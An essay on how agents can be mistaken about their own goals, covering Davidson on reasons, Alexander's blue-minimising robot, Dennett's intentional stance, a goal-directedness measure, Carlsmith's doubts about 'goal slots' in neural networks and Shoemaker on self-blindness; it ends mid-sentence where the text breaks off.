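# An agent's goals and its understanding of them: how instrumental goals go unnoticed

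## Goals, reasons and an agent's picture of itself

An agent is anything that acts in pursuit of goals. People are the standard example, but philosophers also apply the word to animals, organisations and some computer programs. Many agents have beliefs about themselves, including what their goals are, and those beliefs can be wrong. For example, a father may sincerely believe that he works late every night for his children, but keep doing it for years after they have left home and found jobs. He is mistaken about the purpose of his work, even if he does it very well.

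Philosophers discuss such mistakes mainly under the heading of self-knowledge, a term the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) uses to mean knowledge of one's own mental states, such as feelings, beliefs and desires. Psychologists run experiments in which they control what influences a person's choice, then compare that influence with the person's explanation. More recently, researchers have made similar comparisons with language models, the AI systems that produce text. All of this work depends on a few distinctions that people tend to blur when they talk about reasons and motives in everyday life.

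### Goals and beliefs about goals

A *final goal* is something an agent pursues for its own sake. A woman who plays the piano because she loves playing has playing as a final goal. An *instrumental goal* is something an agent pursues because it serves another goal, as when the same woman practises scales to play better. Korsgaard (2012), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, warns against confusing this distinction with the one between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness. Calling a goal final describes its place among the agent's pursuits, so a final goal need not be good in any sense. A man who collects bottle tops for no further purpose has a final goal even if bottle tops are worthless.

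Agents also secure many means without deciding to each time. An *instrumental directive* is a standing instruction or disposition to secure or protect some means, whether or not the agent represents it as such. A driver who refuels whenever the gauge drops below half, without asking herself why, has such a directive. The fuel matters only because it lets her make journeys, but she need not think of any journey when she refuels.

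An *operative goal* is a goal that steers an agent's behaviour. If a guest at a party keeps returning to the kitchen because a certain person is there, being near that person is one of his operative goals, even if he would say that he wanted another drink. Philosophers dispute what makes a goal the agent's own rather than a convenient description applied by an observer, but for now it is enough that the goal affects what the agent does. A *self-model* is the agent's representation of itself, including what it takes its goals to be. A manager who believes he welcomes criticism has that trait in his self-model, and it can remain there even if he repeatedly punishes his critics.

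The last two terms concern explanations. A *stated reason* is the reason an agent gives for what it did. For example, an editor says she rejected a manuscript because the argument was weak. An *operative cause* is a factor that made a difference to what the agent did. If the editor would have accepted the same manuscript when she was fresh, her tiredness was an operative cause of the rejection. Many operative causes, like tiredness, are not goals, so finding the cause of an act may not show whether the agent was pursuing a goal.

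### Three senses of "reason"

A person who asks for the reason for an act may want to know whether anything counts in favour of it, what the agent took to count in favour of it, or why it happened. Philosophers call the answers normative, motivating and explanatory reasons respectively. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the distinction with Shakespeare's *Othello*, in which Iago persuades Othello that his wife, Desdemona, has been unfaithful, and Othello kills her. She has in fact been faithful, so there is no normative reason for the killing, even if infidelity could favour one, which is very doubtful. Othello's motivating reason is her supposed infidelity, which he takes to favour killing her. The explanatory reason is that he *believes* she has been unfaithful. An earlier version of the entry adds his jealousy as a further explanatory reason.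 It helps to explain why he kills her, but he does not take it to count in favour of killing her.

Sometimes one consideration is the answer to all these questions. A finance minister may tax sugary drinks because the tax will reduce child obesity, and that may also be a good reason for the tax. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a corrupt minister who introduces the same tax because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. She does what there is good reason to do, but for a different reason. An observer who asks only whether the policy is sound cannot tell the two ministers apart. The corrupt minister could not establish that her motive was good, even to herself, by reviewing the case for the tax and finding it convincing.

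In the Othello example, Othello deliberates about what Desdemona has or has not done, and hardly ever about his own beliefs and desires. Opponents of the view that motivating reasons are mental states use this as an argument against it. Whether or not that argument succeeds, the observation suggests an ordinary way for a goal to go unnoticed. The goal can guide an agent's reasoning about the world from start to finish without the agent ever thinking about the goal or about itself.

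### Having a reason and acting on it

Davidson's 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001), is the standard modern treatment of the gap between having a reason and acting on it. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many philosophers at the time believed that reasons for action could not be causes, and Davidson did more than anyone to overturn that consensus.

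On Davidson's account, an agent who acts for a reason has a "pro attitude" towards actions of some kind and believes that the action is of that kind. Pro attitudes include desires, moral views, passing urges and much else. Davidson calls the attitude and the belief together the primary reason. In his example, a man wants to light the room, believes that flipping the switch will do it, and flips the switch. Without knowing it, he also alerts a prowler to the fact that he is home. Davidson counts this as one action with several descriptions. The man's reason explains the action when it is described as turning on the light, but not when it is described as alerting the prowler.

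A desire and a matching belief are not enough to explain an action, however. A man may want to lose weight and believe that exercise will help, yet go to the gym for the company. He has a reason to exercise, and he exercises, but not for that reason. Davidson asked what turns the "and" in this description into a "because", and he answered that the primary reason for which someone acted is the one that caused the action. Some of his opponents held that a reason explains an act by fitting it into a familiar pattern. For example, when a driver raises his arm near a turn, we understand the movement once we see it as signalling. Davidson replied that the driver could have had every reason to signal and still have raised his arm for some other reason, so the pattern does not establish why he raised it.

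This is a good reply to the rival view, but it does not prove Davidson's own. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, observes that the causal claim is supported mainly by the lack of a real alternative, and that Davidson's paper gives only necessary conditions for acting on a reason. One of Davidson's own examples shows why they are not sufficient. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he did not let go on purpose. Hieronymi (2011), in *Reasons for Action*, objects more broadly that Davidson's answer has made it harder to see how the agent's own reasons help explain an action. These objections do not affect the simpler point about the man at the gym. Any theory of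 action has to allow for someone who has a reason to do something but does it for a different reason, and the rest of the subject relies on this part of Davidson's paper.

Davidson also recognized that agents can be wrong about their own reasons. Suppose you are poisoning Charles, and you want both to save him pain and to have him out of the way. The first motive pleases you and the second does not, and you may be mistaken about which of them made you do it. Davidson regarded such errors as exceptions. In his view, people usually state their reasons without relying on evidence or observation, though on rare occasions they accept evidence that they were wrong. Speaks points out that if the reason a person acted on depends on what caused the action, it is unclear how the person could know that reason without evidence. Davidson argues that such knowledge is possible but does not explain how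 it works.

A person who names one reason for an action may also be simplifying, even if that reason did play a part. Davidson remarks that what an agent later gives as *the* reason was often one of many considerations at the time.

### The charity director

An invented example brings these distinctions together. The director of a charity for homeless people receives a merger proposal every year or two. She supports some and rejects others, and she always explains herself by the interests of her clients, the people the charity houses and feeds. Suppose that over a long career her decisions have followed this pattern:

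| Would the clients gain? | Would her own post survive? | Her decision | Her stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Supports the merger | The clients will gain |
| Yes | No | Rejects it | The clients would suffer |
| No | Yes | Supports it | The clients will gain |
| No | No | Rejects it | The clients would suffer |

In the first and last rows, the clients' interests coincide with her own, so her explanation fits what she did. The two middle rows, where those interests conflict, show that her decision depends on whether she would keep her job. When that is held fixed, changing the clients' prospects makes no difference. She gives the clients' welfare as her reason, but her decision is caused by whether she would keep her job.

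Real evidence rarely separates the two explanations this clearly. Few directors see enough mergers to fill such a table, and a merger that abolishes the director's post may well cut services too. For many years, her record might contain only proposals on which she would make the same decision under either explanation. Neither the trustees nor the director would then find anything in it to correct her account.

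Even the full table doesn't show how her post affects her decisions. She may see that a merger would help the clients and reject it anyway. Or the threat to her post may bias her reading of the proposal, so that she sincerely concludes that the clients would suffer. In this second case, her motivating reason concerns the clients, while the explanatory reason concerns her job. The threat might also affect her decisions without her having the goal of keeping her post, just as tiredness affected the editor. But if she also delays votes, courts sympathetic trustees and proposes new terms, each time choosing whichever step keeps the post safe, that would count against this third explanation, and it would be natural to say that keeping the post is one of her operative goals.

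### Four ways for goals and self-model to be related

If she does have this goal, she may know it. In that case her speeches about the clients are lies or tact, and her self-model is accurate. Giving a false reason is evidence of a false self-model only if the speaker is sincere.

She may instead have the goal and not know it. The goal of keeping her post steers her decisions but is missing from her self-model, and she would tell a close friend in confidence exactly what she tells the trustees. This case runs against the usual presumption, stated in Wiland's *Reasons for action* (2015), that someone who acts for a reason typically knows that reason in a distinctively first-personal way. Some philosophers would go further and deny that the case can arise for actions she is responsible for. Akeel Bilgrami, as Gertler reports in *Agency and self-knowledge*, holds that we cannot be responsible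 for an action unless we understand the attitudes that motivated it.

A third possibility is that the director believes she has a goal that she lacks. She thinks she would accept any merger that best served the clients, but none of her decisions has ever depended on that aim. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on self-knowledge, Kate trusts her therapist and believes him when he tells her that she distrusts her mother. In fact she trusts her mother, so she has credited herself with an attitude she lacks and overlooked one she has. The director could make both errors together, since someone who already has a satisfying explanation of her conduct has little reason to look for another. Few if any philosophers today would say that such errors are impossible for every kind of mental state.

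Finally, she may know that she wants to keep her post but be wrong about the kind of goal it is. Perhaps she regards the post as a means, because the charity needs someone with her experience. If she still clung to it when an equally able successor was ready, keeping the post would have become a final goal that she mistook for an instrumental one. She might also make the opposite mistake, reproaching herself for loving the position for its own sake, and then resign within a week of discovering that the clients would do better without her. In a milder example from Davidson, James goes to church to please his mother. If we know this, we know his intention, but not whether he enjoys pleasing her or thinks it his duty.

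Mistakes of this last kind are hard for both the person and observers to detect, because people who want a job for its own sake act much like people who want it as a means, as long as the job serves the further goal. A person can also want something in both ways at once. If the director wanted her post in both ways, learning that it no longer helped anyone would weaken her attachment to it but not end it.

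## When a goal belongs to the agent and when only to a description of it

The charity director certainly has goals, even if she is wrong about them. It can be unclear whether a simpler agent has any goals at all. A river does not aim to reach the lowest point, but someone who assumed that it did would often predict its course correctly. An agent that learned about itself by watching its own behaviour could likewise attribute to itself a goal it does not have.

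### The blue-minimising robot

Scott Alexander's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) describes a robot with a camera and a laser on a turret. Its short program moves it forward a set distance, sweeps the camera around and averages the colour values of the pixels. If the blue component passes a threshold, the robot fires the laser at the part of the scene that looks blue, then carries on. People watching it would conclude that it exists to destroy blue things, perhaps cancer cells marked with dye or enemies in blue uniforms.

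Alexander then gives the robot a side module with human-level intelligence. The module cannot read the program, so it can learn about the robot only by watching its behavior. Like the onlookers, it may well conclude that its mission is to rid the world of blue.

Next, the robot enters a room where a grey projector casts a hologram of a blue object. The robot ignores the projector and fires through the hologram, and does the same on every later visit. A machine trying to reduce the amount of blue would destroy the projector. Teaching the module how projectors work makes no difference, because the program still makes the robot scan for blue and fire.

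Finally, someone fits the robot with a lens that inverts colours. The robot doesn't resist, because nothing in its program concerns lenses. It then shoots yellow things, which now register as blue. The module can tell they are yellow. If it believed in its mission, it may be horrified and wonder why it can no longer find the will to destroy blue objects.

Alexander imagines the module hearing several explanations, perhaps that it secretly wants status, contains a second agent that hates yellow, or needs techniques for staying focused on its goal. He thinks each is partly right, but that the main mistake was calling the machine a blue-minimiser in the first place. One could still credit it with a more elaborate goal, such as minimising whatever its current visual system registers as blue, except in holograms. Alexander compares this to overfitting a curve by complicating a formula until it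 passes through every data point. In his view the robot minimises nothing. It is a "behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer", where a utility-maximiser is an agent that chooses whatever best promotes the outcomes it ranks highest. Destroying blue things was a goal of the people who built it. The module credits itself with a goal it does not have, just as Kate credited herself with a distrust of her mother that she did not have.

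### What it takes to have a goal

Whether Alexander is right depends on what it is to have a goal. On an interpretationist account, an agent has a goal if crediting it with that goal is a good way to predict what it does. The best-known version is in Dennett's *True Believers* (1981), which distinguishes several ways of predicting an object's behaviour. One can work from the laws of physics, or from what the object was designed to do, as when people expect an alarm clock to ring at the hour it is set for. Or one can take the *intentional stance*, which means treating the object as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. Dennett holds that any system for which this strategy yields many reliable predictions really does have beliefs and desires.

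An obvious worry is that this makes everything an agent. Dennett considers ascribing to a lectern the belief that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and the desire to stay there. The lectern will indeed stay put, but everyone knew that already, so the desire adds no predictive power. Ascribing a goal to the blue-minimising robot is only slightly more useful. Someone who assumes that it wants to destroy blue things will predict its behaviour well until it meets a hologram, but someone who knows its short program will predict its behaviour perfectly in every case. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, adds the condition that a goal must show what different behaviours have in common when a description of the mechanisms would not. The goal of getting food does this for an animal, which seeks food in many ways and in response to many different sensations. The robot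 doesn't meet the condition because it has only one response to one kind of input.

Alexander accepts that attributing goals to something can be a good way to predict its behavior. In his follow-up, *To What Degree Do We Have Goals*, he says he predicts the computer's moves in the strategy game *Civilization IV* by assuming that it wants to win, although he could never work through its code. He considers this a useful simplification, whereas Dennett thinks predictive success on a large enough scale is all there is to having a goal.

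If Dennett is right, the module's belief is true as long as the blue-destroying description predicts the robot well. The module also has the right kind of evidence, since it watches the robot just as an outsider would. But it may have seen too little, because a description can fit every case so far and still fail in the next room. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay on Dennett's theory, points out that predicting behaviour in new situations requires further assumptions about the mechanism inside.

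A dispositional account ties goals to what an agent is disposed to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a theory of this kind the most widely held view of desire. On that theory, if Nora wants tea, she is disposed to get herself some, and her pleasant thoughts about tea are only side effects. Pineda-Oliva, in *Defending the motivational theory of desire*, likewise holds that a desire is basically a disposition to bring about the thing desired. The hologram room shows that the robot is disposed to fire at whatever registers as blue, not to reduce the amount of blue. On this account the module is wrong about its mission, but it could correct itself by experimenting with lenses and projectors.

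One commenter on Alexander's post disagreed, drawing on the theory of control systems. He argued that in the robot's normal surroundings, the laser keeps the number of blue objects at zero, much as a thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature. The robot therefore has a goal, he concluded, although it is not aware of it. A laser-proof object would not show that the robot lacked this goal, just as a heater too strong for a thermostat to counteract would not show that the thermostat had never controlled the temperature.

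Alexander replied that a real goal stays the same when the context changes. A robot that truly aimed to kill terrorists would stop a hacker from reprogramming it to make cars, since otherwise more terrorists would survive. The follow-up applies the same idea to people. Alexander feels an urge to eat a cookie in front of him but would happily press a button that removed the urge, whereas a boy who wants to be an astronaut would refuse to press one that removed his ambition.

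This is too much to require of every goal. A thirsty man might take a pill that ended his thirst, but while he is thirsty he will try a tap, then a shop, then a neighbour's door, and it would be odd to deny that he is trying to get a drink. The robot doesn't even switch methods in this way, because it has only one and repeats it when it fails. The remaining disagreement is partly about the word "goal". Alexander told the commenter that the robot does have goals on a looser definition, and that his point would then be that they depend on context and involve no reflection.

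On a representational account, having a goal means having an internal state that stands for some outcome and guides behaviour towards it. The robot's program contains a threshold for pixels, but nothing in it stands for the amount of blue in the world. The module's belief would therefore be false even if the robot never met a hologram, and only examining the program could establish this. Dennett thinks people's behaviour undoubtedly shows the patterns that the intentional stance describes. He considers it a separate, unproven claim that similar patterns in the brain produce them, though he expects some loose version of that claim to be correct.

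### A robot that plans

In the comments on *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed a robot that behaves the same way but chooses its actions by their expected results. It models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells. It wants no cell to be blue, and it always predicts that shooting a blue cell will change its colour. This robot also fires at the hologram on every visit, because it expects each shot to work.

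Failure in the hologram room therefore cannot establish Alexander's conclusion by itself, because a machine with no goal and a machine with a goal and an incurable false belief can fail in exactly the same way. His verdict on the original robot is still reasonable, but it rests on the robot's program, which he describes at the start. The side module doesn't know the program, so it could not tell which of the two robots it was in.

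The accounts of goals treat this second robot differently. On the representational account, it has a goal that the first robot lacks. A dispositional theorist can agree if the relevant disposition is to do whatever the agent *expects* to bring about the outcome. An interpretationist has more difficulty, because if the robots behave alike in every circumstance, any description that predicts one also predicts the other. Dennett's method also starts by attributing to an agent the beliefs it ought to have, and an agent that has watched its laser pass through the same hologram a hundred times ought to have stopped trusting the laser.

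Wei Dai asked what such a robot really wants, given that the world is not a grid of coloured cells. One commenter answered that it wants whatever minimises blue cells according to its current model, and that this may not amount to a coherent goal about the real world. Another said that tampering with the camera would serve the robot as well as shooting, unless its goal requires the grid to match reality. A third dismissed the question, saying that such a robot, unlike a person, cannot reflect on what it wants.

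Dennett's remarks on thermostats suggest a partial answer. A thermostat's internal state is about a particular boiler only because someone connected it to that boiler. If it were connected to a water tank, it would regulate the water instead. Similarly, the blue cells in the robot's model stand for blue objects because an ordinary camera links them to blue objects. With the inverting lens in place, they would stand for yellow ones. So a module that believed "I want less blue in the world" could become wrong about its goal without any change to the robot's reasoning.

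### A measure of goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies Dennett's idea with a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). A candidate goal is written as a utility function $U$, which assigns a value to each outcome. MEG measures how much better one can predict an agent's choices by assuming that it pursues $U$ than by assuming that it chooses at random.

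An agent may pursue a goal badly, so the method allows for every level of success. For each level, MacDermott and colleagues find the policy that reaches it while otherwise being as random as possible, so that it assumes nothing else about the agent. (A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.) From this family of model policies, $\Pi_U$, they choose the one that best predicts the agent's actual policy, $\pi$:

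$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi^{*}\in\Pi_U}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi^{*}(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

Here $D$ is a decision, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information the agent bases it on, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options. The first logarithm measures how well the model policy predicts the decision, and the second how well a random guess would do. The formula sums the differences over all decisions and averages the result over the agent's actual behaviour, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$.

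In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, a mouse stands in the middle of a grid, with cheese to its left or right, and $U$ is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. Suppose it moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best model policy does the same, and its average log-probability is −0.50. A random guess gives −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that moved at random would score zero. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because the formula measures how unlikely the mouse's results are to be accidental. They note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

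The formula gives Alexander's robot very different scores in two rooms, although the robot runs the same program in both. Suppose that in an ordinary room the robot can shoot a blue object, shoot a grey one or hold its fire, and that $U$ is 1 if the blue disappears and 0 if it does not. The robot always shoots the blue object, so it scores log 3, about 1.10, the maximum for three options. In the other room it can shoot the hologram, shoot the projector or hold its fire. Only shooting the projector would make the blue disappear, but the robot always shoots the hologram. The best model policy then avoids the projector and chooses equally often between the other two options, so the robot scores about 0.41, or −0.41 with the sign included. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their scores depend on the situations in which the agent acts, and suggest that deliberately changing those situations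 might help separate true goals from spurious ones.

The score also depends on which variables one measures. Any agent that acts predictably gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions, so scoring a language model against the text it produces would be uninformative. The lectern raises the same problem. An agent may also have a strong goal that no one thought to test for, so MacDermott and colleagues interpret a low score only as a lack of evidence for a goal.

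They also prove that if an agent's decisions can affect a later outcome only through certain earlier events, the agent scores at least as high for the earlier events as for the later outcome. For example, an agent with a goal for next week will look at least as goal-directed about tomorrow. High scores therefore cannot show which of the two the agent wants for its own sake. The same difficulty arose over whether the director wanted her post as a means.

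### Winning, or winning by a margin

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such score can be an objective measure of goals. Some of their objections are technical. If there is no cheese in the grid, wandering at random is as good a way to look for it as any other. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, the mouse's behaviour cannot show whether it wanted to be swallowed. MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that an agent scores zero for any outcome it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then the highest available score, so all behaviour counts as equally goal-directed. This reply is weak because the score measures evidence of a goal, and zero is the right score if the mouse's movements give no evidence that it wants to be swallowed, even if it does.

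They also observe that the method assumes a single agent. If two mice compete for the cheese, each has to consider what the other will do, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable. This limits the measure's use, but it doesn't show that the mice have no goals.

Their best objection is that for any goal an agent seems to have, a slightly more specific one fits the same behaviour. A tennis player who wins every match easily may want to win, to win by a certain margin, or to win within an hour, and her results so far may fit all of these equally well. An observer could wait for a match in which a cautious shot would secure victory and a risky one would widen the margin, but even that would leave other candidates, such as wanting a wide margin only against certain rivals.

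A version of this problem appears in experiments by MacDermott and colleagues, who studied agents in a grid where the goal was a region of one to four squares. As the region grew, success became easier and the agents' scores for the true goal fell. But their scores stayed high for the goal that an algorithm picked as the best explanation of their behaviour. The agents had always headed for the nearest goal squares, so the goal that best fitted their behaviour was to reach those squares in particular, which was narrower than the goal the experimenters had optimised them for.

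An agent can also state its own goal more specifically than it holds it. Dennett imagines a customer who orders baked beans and a waiter who asks how many. The customer had no number in mind, so if he gives one, he states a more specific desire than he had when he ordered. Dennett thinks that language constantly forces people to do this. The tennis player who says "I just want to win" may be stating a more specific goal than her dispositions establish.

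Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that measuring goals shows only how well a system fits the framework chosen to describe it. Dennett starts from a similar theory but rejects that conclusion. He argues that people can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it predicts is objective. If two interpretations work equally well, that is also a fact about the system. Dennett's position is stronger. The granularity problem shows that an agent's behaviour may not single out one goal, but it can still rule out many. The player who says she wants to win may be leaving something out, but she would be wrong to say she wanted to lose.

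### Looking for goals inside a network

If an agent's behaviour fits several goals, one could look inside the agent to find out which it has. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this will work in neural networks, the systems of adjustable numerical weights that underlie modern AI. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that networks can realise the same goal in too many ways for anyone to identify it from the weights. But the tasks consisted only of sorting points into two groups, and they admit that the failure may lie with the classifiers. The experiment is poor evidence about what one might find in a larger network while it is working towards a goal.

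Their biological evidence is more relevant. They cite work by El-Gaby and colleagues on how mouse brains track progress through a task. They take this to mean that a mouse can reach a goal without representing it. They also imagine a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. Even a complete record of this mouse's internal states might contain no reference to cheese, because what the mouse is after depends partly on its surroundings.

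Carlsmith raises a related doubt in his report *Scheming AIs*. He says that people who discuss the goals of AI systems often picture a "goal slot" separate from the engine that plans and reasons, so that changing what is in the slot would point the same engine at a new target. He calls this clean goal-directedness and considers it an open question whether neural networks work that way. Their behaviour may instead come from a tangle of impulses and rules of thumb, each active in certain circumstances, with no sharp line between final goals, instrumental goals, beliefs and skills. Carlsmith admits that he is not fully clear about the distinction between the two cases, which he regards as a matter of degree.

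Carlsmith places people somewhere in the middle. A person can work out how to do an unfamiliar task, which takes flexible reasoning about means, but may also reach for a cookie when passing the jar without deciding to. Even a skilled bond trader may do better by instinct than by calculation, though the same instincts would fail in another market. Because fast rules of thumb are so useful in familiar surroundings, he expects even quite advanced AI systems to keep some of them.

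To show how values and abilities can mix, he compares two equally capable applicants for a job on a factory farm. One loves the work, while the other cares deeply about animals and wants the wages to donate to animal charities. The second man will probably do the job worse, because his compassion will distract him and make him gentler with the animals. Replacing one goal would not turn him into the first man, since his compassion also affects what he notices and how he handles a cage.

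An agent built like this could still have an accurate self-model, but the model might have to be a long list of tendencies and their triggers. If the agent named a single goal instead, its answer could predict much of its behaviour but leave out most of the causes.

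## Whether a rational agent must know what it wants

The intelligent module in the blue-minimising robot had to learn about the robot by watching it. People seem able to know their own desires without watching themselves. A man who wants a cup of tea does not have to see himself walking towards the kettle to find out that he wants one. Some philosophers think any rational agent that understands what a desire is must have this ability. If they are right, such an agent is *self-transparent*, meaning that it can know its goals without having to infer them from evidence about itself.

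In *Knowing What I Want*, Byrne divides the ordinary view of self-knowledge into two claims. The first is that people have *peculiar access* to their own minds, a way of learning about them that doesn't work on anyone else's. Jim can know that he wants tea while sitting quietly at his desk, but he has to ask Pam or watch what she does to learn that she wants coffee. The second is that people have *privileged access*, so their beliefs about their own minds are more likely to be knowledge than their beliefs about other people's. Byrne accepts both claims but thinks people know some of their desires less securely than others. Hardly anyone would doubt that Jim wants tea, but it would be quite normal to doubt whether he really wants to run the company or stay single forever. Goals that shape a career or a marriage are more like these desires than like wanting tea.

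### Shoemaker's case against self-blindness

A traditional explanation of peculiar access is that people have an inner sense, a mechanism that detects their mental states much as their eyes detect objects. Sydney Shoemaker pointed out that such a mechanism could break. Blind people reason as well as anyone else, so if there is an inner sense, a perfectly rational person could lack it. Shoemaker called such a person *self-blind*. Parrott (2017) explains in *Self-Blindness and Self-Knowledge* that she would have the concepts of belief and desire and could wonder whether she had a particular belief or desire, but she could find out only in the ways other people could, for example by observing her behaviour. Shoemaker argued that no such person could exist, and therefore that self-knowledge does not come from an inner sense.

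*Shoemaker on self-blindness* (Byrne and Paul, 2015) sets out Shoemaker's main argument as it applies to belief. Imagine a man called George who is as intelligent and rational as anyone and understands what belief is, but is supposedly self-blind. Shoemaker argues that George would not give himself away by saying "It's raining, but I don't believe it is," because he would see how odd that is. George would also work out that he should answer "Do you believe that it's raining?" exactly as he would answer "Is it raining?" Soon he would talk about his beliefs just as everyone else does.

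Shoemaker thought that the argument could be extended, with qualifications, to other mental states. For desire, it would run roughly like this:

1. Suppose that George is rational and has the concept of desire, but can learn what he wants only from the kind of evidence that other people have.
2. He will see that there is something wrong with saying "Please close the window, but I don't want you to", and he will avoid saying it.
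3. More generally, he will see when it is appropriate to say "I want", so he will use these words as other people do.
4. Nothing he says or does will then distinguish him from someone with ordinary knowledge of her desires.
5. If nothing distinguishes them, it is absurd to claim that he lacks this knowledge. One might as well claim that everybody lacks it.
6. George is therefore not self-blind after all, and no one like him could be.

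Shoemaker concluded that an agent's desires and beliefs are not independent of its awareness of them in the way that a tree is independent of the people who see it. On his view, when a rational agent has the right concepts, having a desire is part of what it is to believe that one has it. The agent therefore knows about the desire without having to find it through inner perception.

The third step is shakier for desire than for belief. The sentence about the window comes from MIT's *Rationalism* (2015), a seminar handout that raises the question of whether there are enough sentences of this kind for George to rely on. Another of its examples is a man who says that a run would be most desirable but that he doesn't want to go for one. His remark isn't paradoxical, and most people have been in his position, so George could not use the oddity of such remarks to learn when to say that he wants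 to run.

Byrne and Paul also doubt that George could always hide his condition. Suppose the cat has come in soaking wet and the forecast is for rain, but George is going out without an umbrella, carrying papers that rain would ruin. He has good evidence that it is raining, but he also has the same evidence an onlooker would have that he does not believe it. This will puzzle him, and his puzzlement will reveal his condition. Shoemaker replied that the evidence about George's beliefs has to include the fact that he has evidence of rain, and anyone with that evidence would presumably believe that it was raining. But to have that evidence of rain, George must believe that the cat came in wet. Byrne and Paul object that Shoemaker cannot assume George knows he has this belief, because George is supposed to lack that sort of knowledge.

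The fifth step is weaker still. Byrne and Paul suggest that if George behaves like everyone else, Shoemaker may only have described a good way to fake self-knowledge. They compare George to people with red-green colour blindness, who use other cues to apply the words "red" and "green" and usually don't discover their condition until they take a special test. Nobody discovered colour blindness until 1798. The MIT handout raises the possibility of *confabulation*, in which a person sincerely gives a false or groundless explanation of herself. She can talk about her motives as fluently as someone who knows them, especially as other people rarely contradict what a person says about her own mind.

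Amy Kind replies in *Shoemaker, Self-Blindness and Moore's Paradox* (2003) that Shoemaker conflates self-knowledge with introspective awareness. George has plenty of evidence about himself of the kind that other people have, so he may know his own mind without any introspective awareness of it. His fluent talk would then be a sign of self-knowledge but not of introspection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that even if every rational creature can know its own mind, it might still do so through an inner sense. Kind meant to defend the inner-sense theory, but her reply also matters for knowledge of goals. If George knows his desires only from evidence about himself, he is not self-transparent, and he could miss a desire that leaves little trace in his behaviour.

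Parrott accepts, for the sake of argument, that self-blindness is impossible, but offers a different explanation of why. Rationality may require an agent to be able to find out about its attitudes, even though each attitude is separate from the agent's belief about it and either could occur without the other. Parrott thinks this makes better sense of the fact that people are sometimes ignorant of their desires or mistaken about them.

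Even if Shoemaker's argument against self-blindness succeeded completely, it could not rule out an agent who knows most of its desires and misses an important one. To be self-blind is to have no introspective access at all to states of a certain kind, so the argument allows for occasional failures. Notre Dame's *A guide to Shoemaker’s ‘Self-knowledge and inner sense’* (2004) notes that Shoemaker accepts, for example, that a wounded soldier may not notice his pain until the battle is over.

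Another of Shoemaker's arguments is more directly about individual desires. Rational agents revise their attitudes to keep them consistent, and Shoemaker argues that they must know what those attitudes are to do this rationally. A man who wants to live cheaply and also wants a yacht can hardly decide which to give up unless he knows that he wants both. An obvious objection, also discussed in the MIT handout, is that much of this adjustment might happen automatically. The reply is that some steps, such as running a new experiment to settle which of two beliefs is true, make sense only for someone with beliefs about her beliefs. This is fair, but it covers only the conflicts that an agent deliberately sets out to resolve. Instrumental goals tend to fit well with the goals they serve, so an agent may seldom have this reason to notice them.

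### Wanting something without being in a position to know it

Philosophers call a mental state *luminous* if being in it always puts a person in a position to know that they are in it. Timothy Williamson argued in 2000 that no mental state is luminous. His reasoning can be adapted to a man who sits down to lunch very hungry, eats slowly until he wants nothing more, and asks himself throughout whether he wants more food. His desire fades so gradually that he cannot detect any change from one second to the next.

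Suppose a man eating a meal knows at some second that he wants more food. If he knows it, he could not easily have been wrong. A second later he will feel almost exactly the same and be almost as confident, so if he no longer wanted more then, his earlier confidence would have been too risky to count as knowledge. He must therefore still want more. Now suppose that wanting more food is luminous, meaning that whenever he wants more, he knows it. Then if he wants more at one second, he also wants more at the next, and so on until the end of the meal. But by then he wants no more. Wanting more food is therefore not luminous, and at some point he wanted more without being in a position to know it.

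Some philosophers reply that at least a few states, such as intense sensations, may still be luminous. The argument also shows ignorance only near the borderline, where a desire is about to disappear. It gives no reason to think that a strong goal could steer someone for twenty years unnoticed. Byrne gives a more ordinary example of a belief that is temporarily out of reach. Pam has her new colleague's name on the tip of her tongue but cannot remember it until the train home, when she recalls that it is Andy. She must have believed all along that his name was Andy, because otherwise nothing would explain how she recalled it. But in the office she was in no position to say that she believed it.

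### Answering a question about the mind by looking at the world

In 1982, Gareth Evans influentially suggested that people know what they believe by thinking about the world rather than by searching their minds. If someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you think about armies, alliances and treaties, just as you would if they asked whether there *will* be one. You can then report your answer as your belief. Answering a question about one's own mind in this way is called the *transparency method*, because one looks through the belief to the thing it is about. An agent that uses the method is not necessarily self-transparent, since the method may give it the wrong answer.

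Evans wrote that one *must* look outward in this way. Conlan, Merlo and Wright (2020), in *Eyes Directed Outwards*, think this is clearly wrong, because a person might know straight away that she has never thought about the matter and has no view. They suggest instead that a person *can* settle a question about her mind by settling one about the world.

Byrne turns Evans's remark into a pattern of reasoning:

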